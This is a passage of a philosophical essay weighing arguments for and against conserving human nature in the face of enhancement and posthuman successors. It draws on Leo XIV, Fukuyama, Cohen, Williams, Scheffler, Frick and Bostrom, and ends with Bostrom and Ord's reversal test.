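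Leo might have begun with the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image. As the National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, a commentary on the letter, points out, he begins with human limits instead, which people of every culture know. His argument has a part that anyone might accept and a part that depends on faith:

1. Human beings flourish often through their limits and not merely in spite of them.
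2. Love is one of the goods that depend on these limits, so ending suffering would extinguish love.
3. People do have a calling to become more than they are now, but they reach it through God's grace and not through technology.
4. Therefore people may use technology to serve human life, but humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed".

Leo's distinction between using technology and seeking to surpass the human is mainly about aims. He regards AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance. The same device could serve either aim. A brain implant that lets a stroke patient talk to her husband again serves a human life as it is, but if its makers see it as a step towards people who no longer need bodies or one another, they are treating human life as something to leave behind.

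The third premise shows that Leo does not object to transformation in itself. Christians also hope to become "more than human", and he calls the version that comes through grace the authentic one. Grace is unearned help from God, and it fulfils the person who receives it, so someone who becomes more than human in this way is still human. A transhumanist hopes to get beyond the human condition by skill, and may not mind if the result is no longer human.

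A few months earlier the Vatican published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which a group of Catholic theologians wrote over several years and Leo approved. They call being human both a gift and a task. In their view, nobody constructs or earns human dignity, but each person has to shape an identity from what they have received. The theologians therefore reject the idea that everything given must stay as it is. They warn equally against forgetting human fragility and resigning ourselves to every limit.

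They also think people are drawn to altering humanity because human beings know they are finite and long for something that isn't. People may treat the finite as all there is, escape into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with being finite, or live with the tension in the hope that God will fulfil them. The International Theological Commission describes the transhumanist search for immortality as naive and arrogant presumption, and posthumanism as a kind of escapism that begins by devaluing the human. It uses "posthumanism" chiefly to mean a theory that doubts whether there is any "human form" worth preserving, so a person could accept the theory without expecting posthumans to exist. Like Leo, the Commission refuses to solve the tension between being finite and longing for the infinite by any "substitution or suppression of the human".

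The theologians also make a social objection that brings them close to Fukuyama. They say that dreams of an evolutionary leap rest on an individualistic picture of people and rely on scientific innovation alone, while the market and the pursuit of profit often make people who have few opportunities worse off.

Christian belief itself raises a difficulty for Leo's argument. Christians have traditionally hoped for a life after death in which love is complete and nobody suffers. If such a life is possible, love does not need suffering. Leo could coherently reply that only God can bring this about, and that among mortal people, love always means being open to loss. But his argument would then depend on a claim about what God alone can do rather than a general fact about love, and people who do not share his faith have no reason to accept that claim.

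Ending some suffering is also very different from ending all of it. Parents in countries where few children die still love their children, and a cure for leukaemia would not weaken that love. Leo can agree, since he does not oppose medicine. But then his argument about love counts only against removing the kinds of suffering that love requires, and someone has to find out which kinds those are.

### Whether the bad traits come with the good

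All these writers face Buchanan's objection that human nature is a mixture of good and bad, so we cannot decide what to keep by appealing to it alone. His example of a bad trait, which Groll and Lott quote, is a tendency to think badly of outsiders. Some biologists believe this tendency is a widespread product of evolution, and people might fight fewer wars if they had less of it. Buchanan compares human nature to a painter's canvas. Its size limits what the painter can do, and she should keep that in mind while she works on it. But the limit is no reason against getting a different canvas, and she may have good reasons to want one.

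Fukuyama replies, much as some readers of *Three Worlds Collide* did, that our bad traits cannot be removed on their own. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, people with no feelings of exclusivity would not be loyal, and people who never felt jealous would never feel love. Changing one important trait therefore changes the traits linked to it, and we will never be able to foresee the result.

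This is a fair warning, but Fukuyama overstates it. Some people are much less jealous than others and love their husbands or wives just as well, so strong love doesn't require strong jealousy, at least within the ordinary range. Buchanan sees no reason to believe that removing some of the bad in human nature would endanger the good enough to make it impermissible. How much evidence we should demand surely depends on the change. An adult who takes a drug she can stop taking next month needs less evidence than a government that wants to alter every child born from now on.

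Groll and Lott give a more philosophical reply, which distinguishes two meanings of "human nature". They accept that typical human traits, which they call human nature in the statistical sense, are a mixture of good and bad. But they think we also have an idea of the "human form", meaning how a human life goes when nothing interrupts or distorts it, and that what belongs to this form is good for human beings. If 90% of adults had a heart defect that made them nap every afternoon at three, the nap would be statistically normal but would still come from a defect. Groll and Lott say the same of bias against outsiders, because calling it a bias already implies that someone's judgement has gone wrong.

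To the objection that they have simply defined the bad traits out of human nature, they reply that nobody can call anything a defect without some idea of what a proper human life is like. This seems right. But they don't explain what the human form contains, so they can't say whether, for example, strong partiality towards one's own family is a defect or part of the form. Anyone who wants to protect a trait therefore still has to explain what is good about it.

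Groll and Lott do help to show how such an explanation might go. A deer's skin is easy to pierce as a side effect of being flexible enough for quick movement, and a deer with skin both flexible and tough would be better off. Our vulnerability to heartbreak is different. Loving someone requires trust and openness, which are what allow that person to hurt us, so no engineer could keep the openness and remove the risk. This is a more careful version of Leo's claim about love and suffering, and it needs no religion. It supports keeping the capacity for heartbreak, and perhaps for grief, but not for toothache.

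Even then, Groll and Lott conclude only that there is some reason not to remove such a vulnerability, and that other reasons might outweigh it. They think their view gives modest support to enhancement, and do not regard it as conservative. Better eyesight, and possibly the ability to fly, might help people live well as humans.

They are stricter about very radical changes. A tiger given the ability to do philosophy would have to change so much that it would no longer be a tiger, so nobody could say that the change had been good for the tiger. In the same way, they think it makes no sense to justify turning people into something wholly unlike humans by saying that it would be good for those people. This takes away one common argument for radical enhancement, but it does not show that the new creatures would have worse lives, or that nobody should create them.

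### A species that has never stood still

Buchanan (2012) argues in *Better Than Human* that the human genome has always been unstable, so intervening in it is no offence against nature. Fukuyama raises a similar objection to his own view. Our emotional responses are by-products of an evolutionary process that has gone on for millions of years and will probably continue, and he asks why dignity should depend on keeping the ones we happen to have now.

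He answers that human nature has still given the species "a stable continuity". It doesn't have to be eternal, just as a river that has shifted its course over ten thousand years can still mark a border today. Groll and Lott likewise say that life forms are not unchanging essences. Evolution has also been slow. A baby from the time of the first cities would probably grow up quite normally in a modern family, but a few generations of engineering might produce children who would not.

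The reply works, but once defenders of human nature admit that human nature changes, they can no longer object to a change merely because it departs from what humans were like before. They have to object to its speed, its direction or the fact that somebody planned it. An extremely slow alteration that kept the capacity for love would avoid most of these objections.

### How anyone could know what is essential

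In *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, the philosopher Owen Goldin (2026) calls himself "a kind of bioconservative", so he raises his doubts as a sympathizer. He asks how we are to know what the human essence is if we have a duty to protect it.

One method is the "heuristics of fear" that the philosopher Hans Jonas recommended. We imagine people who have altered themselves and notice whether the picture revolts us. If it does, we have learned something about what we value. In Goldin's examples, a person with an artificial heart does not frighten us, but a person whose brain has a wireless link to other brains does. We might infer that thinking with one's own brain is essential to being human, but having one's original heart is not.

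Kass relies on repugnance more broadly, and says that anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance must prove their case. Goldin thinks this standard is too permissive. Not long ago many people felt repugnance at marriages between black and white people, and by Kass's reasoning they could have taken the feeling as evidence that such marriages violated something precious. That feeling was widespread, so Kass can't exclude it by limiting his claim to widespread feelings. Goldin says repugnance reveals what people fear, and they may be wrong to fear it.

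Jonas is in a slightly better position, because he asks about beings who do not exist yet, and Goldin doubts that people can be socially prejudiced against them. But Goldin sees no reason to trust gut feelings about future technology either. Many people's feelings about strange new bodies may well draw on how they already feel about disabled people or foreigners.

Goldin's own proposal borrows from Martha Nussbaum, who is among Kass's sharpest critics. She judges societies by whether they let people exercise basic human capabilities, such as thinking for themselves, feeling a full range of emotions, forming attachments and playing. To draw up such a list, one studies what people in many cultures and periods have valued, and doesn't rely on one person's reactions. Goldin suggests using the list to judge alterations:

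- A hive mind, in which people no longer had thoughts and choices of their own, would violate several capabilities at once, so he would prevent any technology that moved far in that direction.
- Drugs or surgery that restored emotional balance would be welcome, but a treatment that made someone immune to every unpleasant emotion would not.
- Artificial limbs and implants that treat brain disorders would raise no objection.
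- Genetically engineered athletes might be a threat to play, because they could ruin sport as we know it.

The list does not settle every case. Nussbaum sees no problem with extending life indefinitely, but Goldin, whose intuitions are with Kass, wonders whether ageing and facing death gracefully might themselves be capabilities. Two people could accept the same method and still disagree about a change as large as indefinite life extension.

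Goldin also raises a deeper problem. The method identifies what people value now and have valued before. Suppose that over two centuries people gradually connect their brains to machines and to each other. Most of them might stop caring about choosing for themselves, yet still sincerely call themselves human. If they then surveyed what humans value, independent choice would no longer be on the list. Goldin admits he doesn't know what would prevent this. The method gives no reason why our list should have authority over theirs.

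His proposal still improves on repugnance, because other people can check it against history and correct it. But it shows only what has been good for creatures like us, and no survey of human cultures can establish whether very different creatures could have good lives without some of these capabilities.

### How much each argument rules out

None of the secular arguments rules out every deep change to human nature. They count against different changes.

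| Argument | Changes it counts against | Changes it leaves open | Religious premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights (Fukuyama) | Those that divide people into higher and lower kinds | Those that everyone receives alike | None |
| Good and bad traits come together (Fukuyama) | Large changes with unpredictable results | Changes that people come to understand well | None |
| Mastery (Kass and Sandel) | A general effort to design people | Treating disease, and changes that nobody planned | Optional |
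| Heartbreak and love (Groll and Lott) | Removing vulnerabilities that love requires | Removing pain that serves no such purpose | None |
| Basic capabilities (Goldin) | Loss of a capability that people everywhere value | Changes that preserve or extend the capabilities | None |
| Limits and grace (Leo XIV) | Any attempt to replace or surpass humanity | Using technology to serve human beings | Needed for the full conclusion |

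Fukuyama sometimes sounds as if he wants more than his arguments support. The American Prospect's review of his book quotes his wish to protect "the full range of our complex, evolved natures" from attempts at self-modification. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every modification. Yet in his talk he was willing to let doctors correct the genes that cause Huntington's disease, even though the patient's descendants would inherit the correction. He recommends allowing therapy and preventing "human redesign". His argument about rights does not fully support even this policy, because a redesign that reached everybody at once would create no new inequality. He would doubt that redesign could ever happen so fairly, and he may be right.

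Only Leo and the theologians rule out replacing humanity in all circumstances, even if everyone wanted it and it went well for all concerned. Leo's argument about limits and love can persuade people of any faith or none, but it protects only some of our traits. To rule out replacement entirely, he also needs the belief that human dignity is God's gift and that only God can complete it. He still allows for some deep change, since he believes grace changes people more deeply than any technology could.

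Sandel's argument, oddly, counts against trying to make human nature last. He values our acceptance of what we did not choose, and nobody chose evolution. Stopping it from turning our descendants into another species would take constant genetic supervision, with engineers correcting each generation back towards the original. Sandel would have as much reason to object to such thorough mastery as to designing children.

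## The view that humanity is worth conserving because it exists and is ours

A person can want humanity to continue without thinking that human nature is sacred, or even that it is better than whatever might replace it. People feel this way about much smaller things, such as pets. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a family with an old, arthritic dog. A friend offers them a puppy who is friendlier and better at playing with the children. Most families would keep the old dog, even if they admitted that the puppy would make a better pet.

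G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, thought this attitude is reasonable and that people may take it towards human beings in general. If he was right, someone can reasonably want to conserve humanity because it is valuable and already here, without having to find a human essence or show that God gave people their dignity.

### Why refuse a slightly better replacement

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. He distinguishes between valuing a thing and valuing the amount of value it holds. Someone who cares only about the amount would destroy a fine statue if the material could be used for a slightly finer one. Cohen thinks this person mistreats the statue by seeing it as a mere container for beauty. Someone who values the statue itself has a reason to regret losing it, even if its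 replacement is more beautiful.

Cohen calls this kind of value "particular value", the value of a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. He also describes "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress for this reason, even if she could buy a prettier one.

The bias can be outweighed. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013) formulates the rule that people should replace an existing thing only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is the thing's value, y is the value of its replacement and Δ(x) is the thing's particular value.

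Suppose a bronze statue has a value of 100 and a particular value of 20, and a sculptor offers to melt it down and cast a new one. If the new statue would be worth 110, the owner should refuse, because the gain of 10 is less than the particular value that would be lost. If it would be worth 125, he should accept, because the gain of 25 is greater, though Cohen thinks he should still be sorry about the old statue. These numbers are invented. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how much weight the conservative reason should have.

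Bader points out that the rule has an odd consequence. Suppose every statue has a particular value of 20 once it exists, and somebody has already wrongly replaced the original with a statue worth 115.

| Value of the new statue | If the original (100) still stands | If the replacement (115) stands |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Keep the original | Keep the replacement |
| 125 | Replace the original | Keep the replacement |
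| 140 | Replace the original | Replace the replacement |

In the middle row, the right decision depends on an earlier mistake. The owner should have held out for the statue worth 125, but now that he has the one worth 115, he should keep it. Bader concludes that Cohen is wrong to treat the bias as extra value, and that a more promising view is that existing things have a status people must respect. Either way, the example suggests that a bad replacement is hard to undo, because if people replaced themselves with mediocre posthumans, those posthumans would have their own claim to stay.

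Pugh and colleagues suspect that much of the bias is about history. They imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* to make an even better statue of Eve. Most people today would want him to leave the *David* alone. But if he finished the *Eve* and thought of an improvement the same afternoon, destroying it to start again would seem much less bad. Both statues exist, but only the *David* has centuries of admirers. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can accept many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of an object's value. They would then have a reason to keep humanity too, since its replacements, however happy, would not have lived through its history.

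### Envy, artificial flesh and a college

Cohen asks whether he would want genetic engineers to eliminate envy. He would not want them to remove all our bad features, partly because these features help make humans "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". Another reason he gives for preserving human beings is that "they are us". Fukuyama thinks bad traits can't be removed without damaging good ones, but Cohen could want to keep some envy even if removing it did no such damage.

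Pugh and colleagues, who mostly favour enhancement, think this view avoids the usual objection that evolved traits have no special authority. Cohen can agree that they have none, because he would have had the same reason to conserve human nature if it had evolved differently.

But Cohen has to explain what the existing thing is. A child whom engineers might design next year does not exist yet, so nobody loses anything when she is born without envy. Cohen's reason applies to her only if humanity is itself an existing thing that can lose its character, as a college can while its members come and go.

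He discusses at length his Oxford college, All Souls, which he wanted to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues note that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without becoming something else, but that turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. They call changes of the first kind "organic", roughly meaning that the college keeps enough of its form and function for people to recognise their shared history in it. Being gradual is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be organic. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil the college even if builders took forty years to put it up, while electricians might wire the whole place in a week and do no harm.

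By this standard, some posthumans would continue humanity and others would replace it. Descendants who lived for five hundred years but still fell in love, quarrelled and buried their friends would probably continue it, while a single shared mind would be closer to a replacement. Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Sparrow's case in which people arrange for all future babies to be girls. They think the conservative bias could give people a reason to refuse such a break with the past even if it led to a better outcome. They also point out that average IQ scores have risen over the generations and violence has declined, and hardly anyone thinks humanity lost something it should have kept in these changes.

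Cohen was less relaxed about slow change. He imagines a man who has for some time been replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and he calls the scene "ghastly". Many people with artificial hips would not see replacing body parts that way. If the man's memories and affections survive, he seems to be preserving himself, much as a college does when it replaces worn stone.

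What Cohen's rule allows also depends on whether a step counts as a change or a replacement. Suppose that humanity could become much better in ten steps, each worth 10 points, and that each step would replace one kind of creature with another. If humanity's particular value is 20, the rule would forbid the first step but allow a single leap worth 100. A conservative would be strange to prefer the leap. He can avoid this result by saying that small steps usually change a thing without replacing it, so the rule doesn't apply to them. But then he has no objection to any such step, and his descendants may end up as different from him as the leap would have made them.

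In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) imagines that people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better at enjoying intellectual pleasures, and feel better overall. Nebel thinks it would be reasonable to regret this. That seems right, and the example supports regret even if the change takes a thousand years and nobody who lives through it notices, though it doesn't show that the change would be wrong.

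### Williams on loyalty to human beings

Cohen's remark that human beings "are us" is close to the main idea of Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Many philosophers object to favouring humans merely because they are human, and call it "speciesism" to suggest a likeness to racism. Williams replies that these critics misunderstand what people are doing when they favour humans.

Williams thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans matter more to the universe. He says that nothing matters to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view. Human beings matter more *to us*, which is hardly surprising. If people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they do everything they can to get them out, without needing to know how intelligent they are.

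Critics may answer that a racist could say the same about his own race. Williams replies that racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. They either discriminated without explanation or, when pressed for one, said that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false and served to keep the system going. By contrast, people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and don't support it with further claims. Humans do have literature and technology, but Williams asks what that has to do with whether humans may eat other animals.

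Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. A critic could call it a prejudice so deep that people can't even invent reasons for it. Williams also notes that other animals cannot ask us to justify how we treat them, whereas oppressed human groups eventually spoke for themselves. Posthumans could speak for themselves too. If a genetically altered woman asked why a hospital had put her at the end of the queue, "you're not one of us" would sound much like what a racist says. Williams's distinction between favouring humans and racism is therefore more convincing when applied to insects than to our descendants.

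### Benevolent rulers and a hostile fleet

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that such societies become unstable if a species is too self-assertive. So they propose to govern us and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether people who oppose speciesism would have us join the aliens on principle, not merely because we couldn't beat them.

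He expects many readers to feel that they should not. The aliens may be right that the world would be more peaceful, but a person can still ask which side he is on. He uses the case to argue that loyalty to one's species is a moral idea people already have, much like loyalty to a people or a culture, and that it doesn't depend on thinking humans are the best creatures.

As with the Superhappies' proposal in *Three Worlds Collide*, dislike of the change is hard to separate from dislike of being forced. The people of a colony may resist a foreign empire that would govern them well, even if they have no special loyalty to their species.

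In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog post about whether machines might replace us, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth. They learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. Humanity might be able to stop them with microbes or a computer virus. Alexander expects that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want humanity to win. Yet the aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own.

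Alexander doubts that this preference is speciesist. Nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property explain why we may resist, and that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. If the fleet were instead heading for a planet of peaceful nonhumans, most people would think the inhabitants had every right to defend themselves, which supports his view.

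So the reaction to the fleet is little evidence about whether humanity should be conserved for its own sake, since the prospect of mass murder is enough to explain it. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post about the ethics of animal research, also applies Williams's question about taking sides to a hostile invasion, where the question is much easier to answer. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not want to replace us by force. He would also want to know whether the machines were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. Someone who shares Williams's loyalty to humanity could be sad about even a peaceful replacement.

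It is less clear what loyalty requires when the newcomers are posthumans rather than aliens, because posthumans might be our great-great-grandchildren, each generation raised by one only slightly different from itself. A mother whose son chooses a brain implant doesn't usually feel that he has joined the other side. If such changes continued gradually, there might never be a moment when anyone could sensibly ask which side they were on. Finneron-Burns draws a firmer line, because her definition of humanity includes human bodies and so excludes machines. She defends this definition with Williams's idea, arguing that the kinship we feel with our own kind matters to us.

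### Projects that need people to come after us

Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about in their own lives. He asks them to imagine living out their normal lifespans, but with humanity dying out soon afterwards. Most people would feel despair at this, and many of their projects would no longer make sense to them (New Statesman, 2020). A scientist might lose interest in working on a cure for cancer that she expected to take eighty years. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) takes this to imply that much of what people value depends on a background confidence that humanity will survive.

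Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that these attachments give us some of our strongest reasons to care about the distant future, and that they don't depend on a duty to promote the good. He lists four kinds:

- Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself.
- Reasons of interest come from the fact that our own lives would be poorer without the prospect of successors.
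- Reasons of valuation arise because valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.
- Reasons of reciprocity arise because later people depend on us for their world, while we depend on them for the point of much that we do.

Posthumans would satisfy some of these reasons easily. A mathematician who hopes that someone will finish her proof may not care whether that person has a human body. But a poet who writes in Welsh about losing his father needs readers who know the language and understand what it is to lose a father. The cancer researcher is in between. If her descendants were immune to cancer, she would have no patients, but what she wanted would have happened.

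Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, notes that Scheffler thinks it essential to focus on future *generations* rather than on future persons or sentient beings in general. A generation normally grows up among older people and takes over from them. Altered children could do this, and so perhaps could machines that people brought up as children. But if a population of happy machines started up a century after the last human died and knew nothing of us, they would be persons without being our next generation.

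Gradual change therefore helps more here than it does with Cohen's argument. Each generation could hand its unfinished work to a slightly different one, which would understand most of it. Perhaps nobody will care about any of today's projects in fifty thousand years, but that may well be true even if human nature never changes. Few people would write a symphony only on the condition that audiences will still want it that far in the future.

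Reasons of this kind depend on people having the attachments. The philosopher Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong our species will be partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic choice. If the last generation lost interest in anything beyond its own lifetime, Scheffler's reasons would have much less force for its members, but earlier generations would still have had a reason to prevent that loss.

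### Humanity's value for its own sake

Johann Frick's claim depends less on anyone's projects. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. He thinks the right response is to sustain it.

Frick contrasts this with the view that we should prevent extinction in order to maximise the number of happy lives. Finneron-Burns explains that on this second view, it is no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. Frick wants a reason to make humanity last that isn't also a reason to make it more numerous. Cherishing and protecting a thing, such as the Great Sphinx, doesn't commit anyone to making more things like it.

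Finneron-Burns objects that people die, whereas the Sphinx doesn't. Humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. This doesn't seem to defeat Frick's view. Loving an old wood gives a forester a reason to plant saplings in it, but not to cover the next county with trees. But Frick does have to value humanity as something over and above the people who make it up, as Cohen values the college.

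Posthumans might have all the capacities that Frick thinks make humanity special, and some might have them to a greater degree than we do. If only these capacities mattered, any creature that had them would be an equally good substitute. But a person can love a thing for its qualities and still not accept a copy. Someone who cherishes humanity in this way would want posthumans to continue humanity's history, not merely to have the same capacities.

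One of Frick's cases suggests that he cares whether people know about the generations before them. He imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of their predecessors. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Posthumans who read Sophocles and remember the Black Death might therefore be a better continuation of what Frick values than unaltered humans who know nothing of their past. He also wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", so he wouldn't insist on preserving human bodies in misery.

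### Whether this is only favouritism

Savulescu, who wrote the paper on Cohen with Pugh and Kahane, has accused Williams of prejudice. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), which defends Williams, Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership.

The charge has less force against Cohen and Frick, because particular value and final value don't depend on who is judging. If humanity has them, an alien should see a reason to preserve us, just as we might have a reason to preserve a civilisation of octopuses that we had nothing to do with.

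The objection has more force against the claim that humans matter because they are ours. The best reply is that partiality is often acceptable within limits. Parents may spend their savings on their own children, but they may not steal from other people's. Similarly, people might be entitled to have human children instead of using their resources to build happier machines, but this would not by itself justify enslaving machines that already exist or switching them off. Loyalty can also allow for change. Teaching a child to read is not disloyal, though replacing her with a better child would be. Williams feared that the wish to improve humanity could turn into hatred of it, but Pugh and colleagues answer that parents accept their children unconditionally and still try to change them for their own good.

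### Whether it would have protected slavery

A bias towards what exists might seem to support every bad institution that has lasted. In 1800 a slaveholder could have said that his way of life had a long history, that he was attached to it and that nobody could be sure of its replacement.

Cohen first answers that the bias protects only what is valuable. Nebel similarly argues that the Nazi Party might have been better off if it had survived, but that nobody had any reason to care about it for its own sake. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the conservative bias. Slavery itself is not worth keeping, though the slaveholder's house might be, and perhaps the songs the enslaved people sang in his fields.

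This is a good answer for institutions, but it allows more changes to human nature than Cohen may have wanted. If a tendency to despise outsiders regularly leads to unjust treatment, justice seems to favour removing it, however central it is to human nature. Pugh and colleagues go further. Cohen believed that justice requires societies to reduce the effects of bad luck, and nobody chooses their natural talents. They infer that he should have supported strong forms of genetic enhancement for people born with less talent. Cohen could still object if there were a fairer remedy that left people's natures alone, such as paying everyone well.

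The answer also requires people to know what is valuable, and in 1800 many people were badly wrong about that. A conservative who trusted his own attachments could easily have defended slavery in good conscience. To see his mistake, he would have needed to listen to criticism from those who suffered under slavery.

### Why keep this moment

Humanity has changed before. Fifty thousand years ago, someone with Cohen's view could have wanted to conserve the humans of that time, and if they had succeeded, there would have been no writing. It can therefore seem arbitrary to start conserving humanity now.

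Cohen can accept that the moment is arbitrary. A woman who loves her husband might have married somebody else if she had taken a different train, and would then have had reason to be loyal to that man. That doesn't mean she should be willing to exchange her husband now. Likewise, the people of fifty thousand years ago had some reason to value what they were, although a large enough gain could have outweighed that reason.

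Nebel raises a harder case about Cohen's favourite college, All Souls. Suppose it became a Christian rock label, and the fellows could reverse the change the next day. A bias in favour of whatever exists gives them some reason to keep the label and no reason to bring back the college. Nebel thinks Scheffler's kind of conservatism does better, because it is based on what people actually value, and nobody has had time to become attached to the label. After a century people might well be attached to it, and the case for reversing the change would be weaker.

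Cohen's argument gives someone alive today a reason to hesitate before replacing humanity, and a stronger one if the gain is small or uncertain or if nobody could reverse the change. But if posthumans came to exist and lived well, they would have the same kind of reason to conserve themselves, and could cite it against anyone who wanted to turn them back into us. The argument therefore doesn't show that our attachments should always take priority over theirs.

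Wanting humanity to last also doesn't mean wanting its present values to last. All Souls stayed the same college while its fellows changed their minds about religion and admitting women. If a founder had somehow made every later fellow agree with him, he would have ended the arguments that are much of what a college is for. Scheffler's reasons also count against such control, because many projects need successors who can find mistakes in them. A historian who hopes later scholars will continue her work would have little to hope for if they could never conclude that she was wrong.

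## The view that altered beings and successors count by the lives they lead

Cohen's reason for refusing a replacement is outweighed when the replacement is good enough, so a lot depends on how good the lives of beings very unlike us could be. Transhumanists think they could be far better than any human life. They also tend to hold that a posthuman's friendships and discoveries would matter as much as ours, because what counts about a being is the life it leads. A few writers go further and conclude that humanity should let something better replace it.

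### Goods that human beings cannot reach

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to improve. He compares us with chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or the finer points of friendship. Humans may be just as unable to understand what posthumans would care about. The ways of living open to us are a tiny part of what is physically possible, and Bostrom thinks some of the others may be extremely valuable.

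Bostrom notes that seventy or eighty years is often too short for a scholar or a city planner to finish even one large project. Had Beethoven and Goethe stayed alive and healthy until today, he says, they might have turned into old grumps who talked only about their youth, but they might also have matured as artists in ways we can barely imagine. He takes this possibility as a reason to develop the means of finding out.

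The range of possible lives presumably contains new kinds of misery too. Bostrom recommends careful, gradual exploration and warns that the same technologies could be used to cause enormous harm. His argument therefore supports trying changes and seeing how they go much more than it supports changing everybody at once.

### Whether posthuman goods could already be our values

Someone might ask why they should care about goods they can't understand. Bostrom answers with a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis, and his argument goes like this:

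1. A thing counts among your values exactly when you would wish to desire it, supposing that you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as you could.
2. You can therefore have values that you don't want now, and don't even want to want, because you don't know them well enough.
3. Some posthuman ways of living may be like this. You cannot be fully acquainted with them, because you lack the necessary senses or intelligence.
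4. So they may be values for you already, because of what you are like now.
5. Pursuing them therefore need not mean giving up your present values.

Suppose a man finds string quartets boring, but would wish he enjoyed them if he could hear in them what his wife hears. On Lewis's theory, quartets are already a value for him, and learning to love them would not betray who he is. Bostrom thinks a posthuman pleasure might already be a value for all of us in the same way.

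The argument shows that welcoming posthuman lives is consistent with caring about human ideals. It doesn't show that any particular posthuman life passes Lewis's test, since full acquaintance with that life might instead put us off it. The test is also harder to apply to posthuman lives than to quartets. The husband can take lessons and remain much the same man, but a person might have to become posthuman to be fully acquainted with a posthuman good. It is disputed whether values held after a change can justify that change.

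Bostrom also considers whether a person could survive becoming posthuman. Christian theologians have faced a similar question about souls that lose many of their bodily attributes before entering heaven. Bostrom thinks people can survive large additions more easily than large losses. A woman who gains a much better memory for music but keeps her existing memories, activities and feelings is surely still herself, just as she would be after a university education.

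For more drastic changes, Bostrom argues instead that people care about things other than their own survival, and may prefer future people to be posthuman if those people would have more worthwhile lives. This avoids Groll and Lott's objection that a tiger gains nothing by turning into a philosopher, but it shifts his argument from what would be good for people who exist now to whom we should bring into existence.

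### Dignity outside the human species

Kass has argued that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, as when a person bears an illness with dignity. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have both, and might even be morally better than we are.

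Bostrom points out that the people in *Brave New World*, whom Kass offers as a warning, are not posthumans. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, leaving them with intellectual and emotional powers well below ours. He regards the novel as a story about crippling people. Kass could answer that citizens who wanted contentment might choose something similar for themselves, but he would then be objecting to a bad choice rather than to enhancement itself.

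Fukuyama fears that if people stop thinking of dignity as uniquely human, infants or disabled people may lose some of the respect they now receive. Bostrom replies that extending respect to more beings need not reduce anyone else's. Western societies have come to give full moral status to women, men without property and people who are not white, without anyone else losing theirs.

The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predict that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom expects a continuous range of more and less altered people instead of two hostile camps. He adds that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't. This comparison is more reassuring about modest enhancements than about a posthuman who could overpower everyone without allies. Bostrom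 admits that such a being would be a special case, and says its makers would have to ensure it had humane inclinations.

### The reversal test

Even people who accept that posthumans could have good lives often feel that we should leave human nature roughly as it is. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of this feeling comes from status quo bias, an undue preference for whatever already exists.

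One of the studies they cite surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In both groups, most customers chose the arrangement they already had (60.2% of those with the reliable supply and 58.3% of those with the unreliable one). Only 5.7% of those with the reliable supply chose the cheaper, less reliable arrangement that the other group had, and only 5.8% of those with the unreliable supply chose the more reliable one.

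Bostrom and Ord's test looks for the same pattern in judgements about human traits:

1. Take a trait that comes in degrees, and a proposal to change it that someone thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same person whether changing it in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences.
3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
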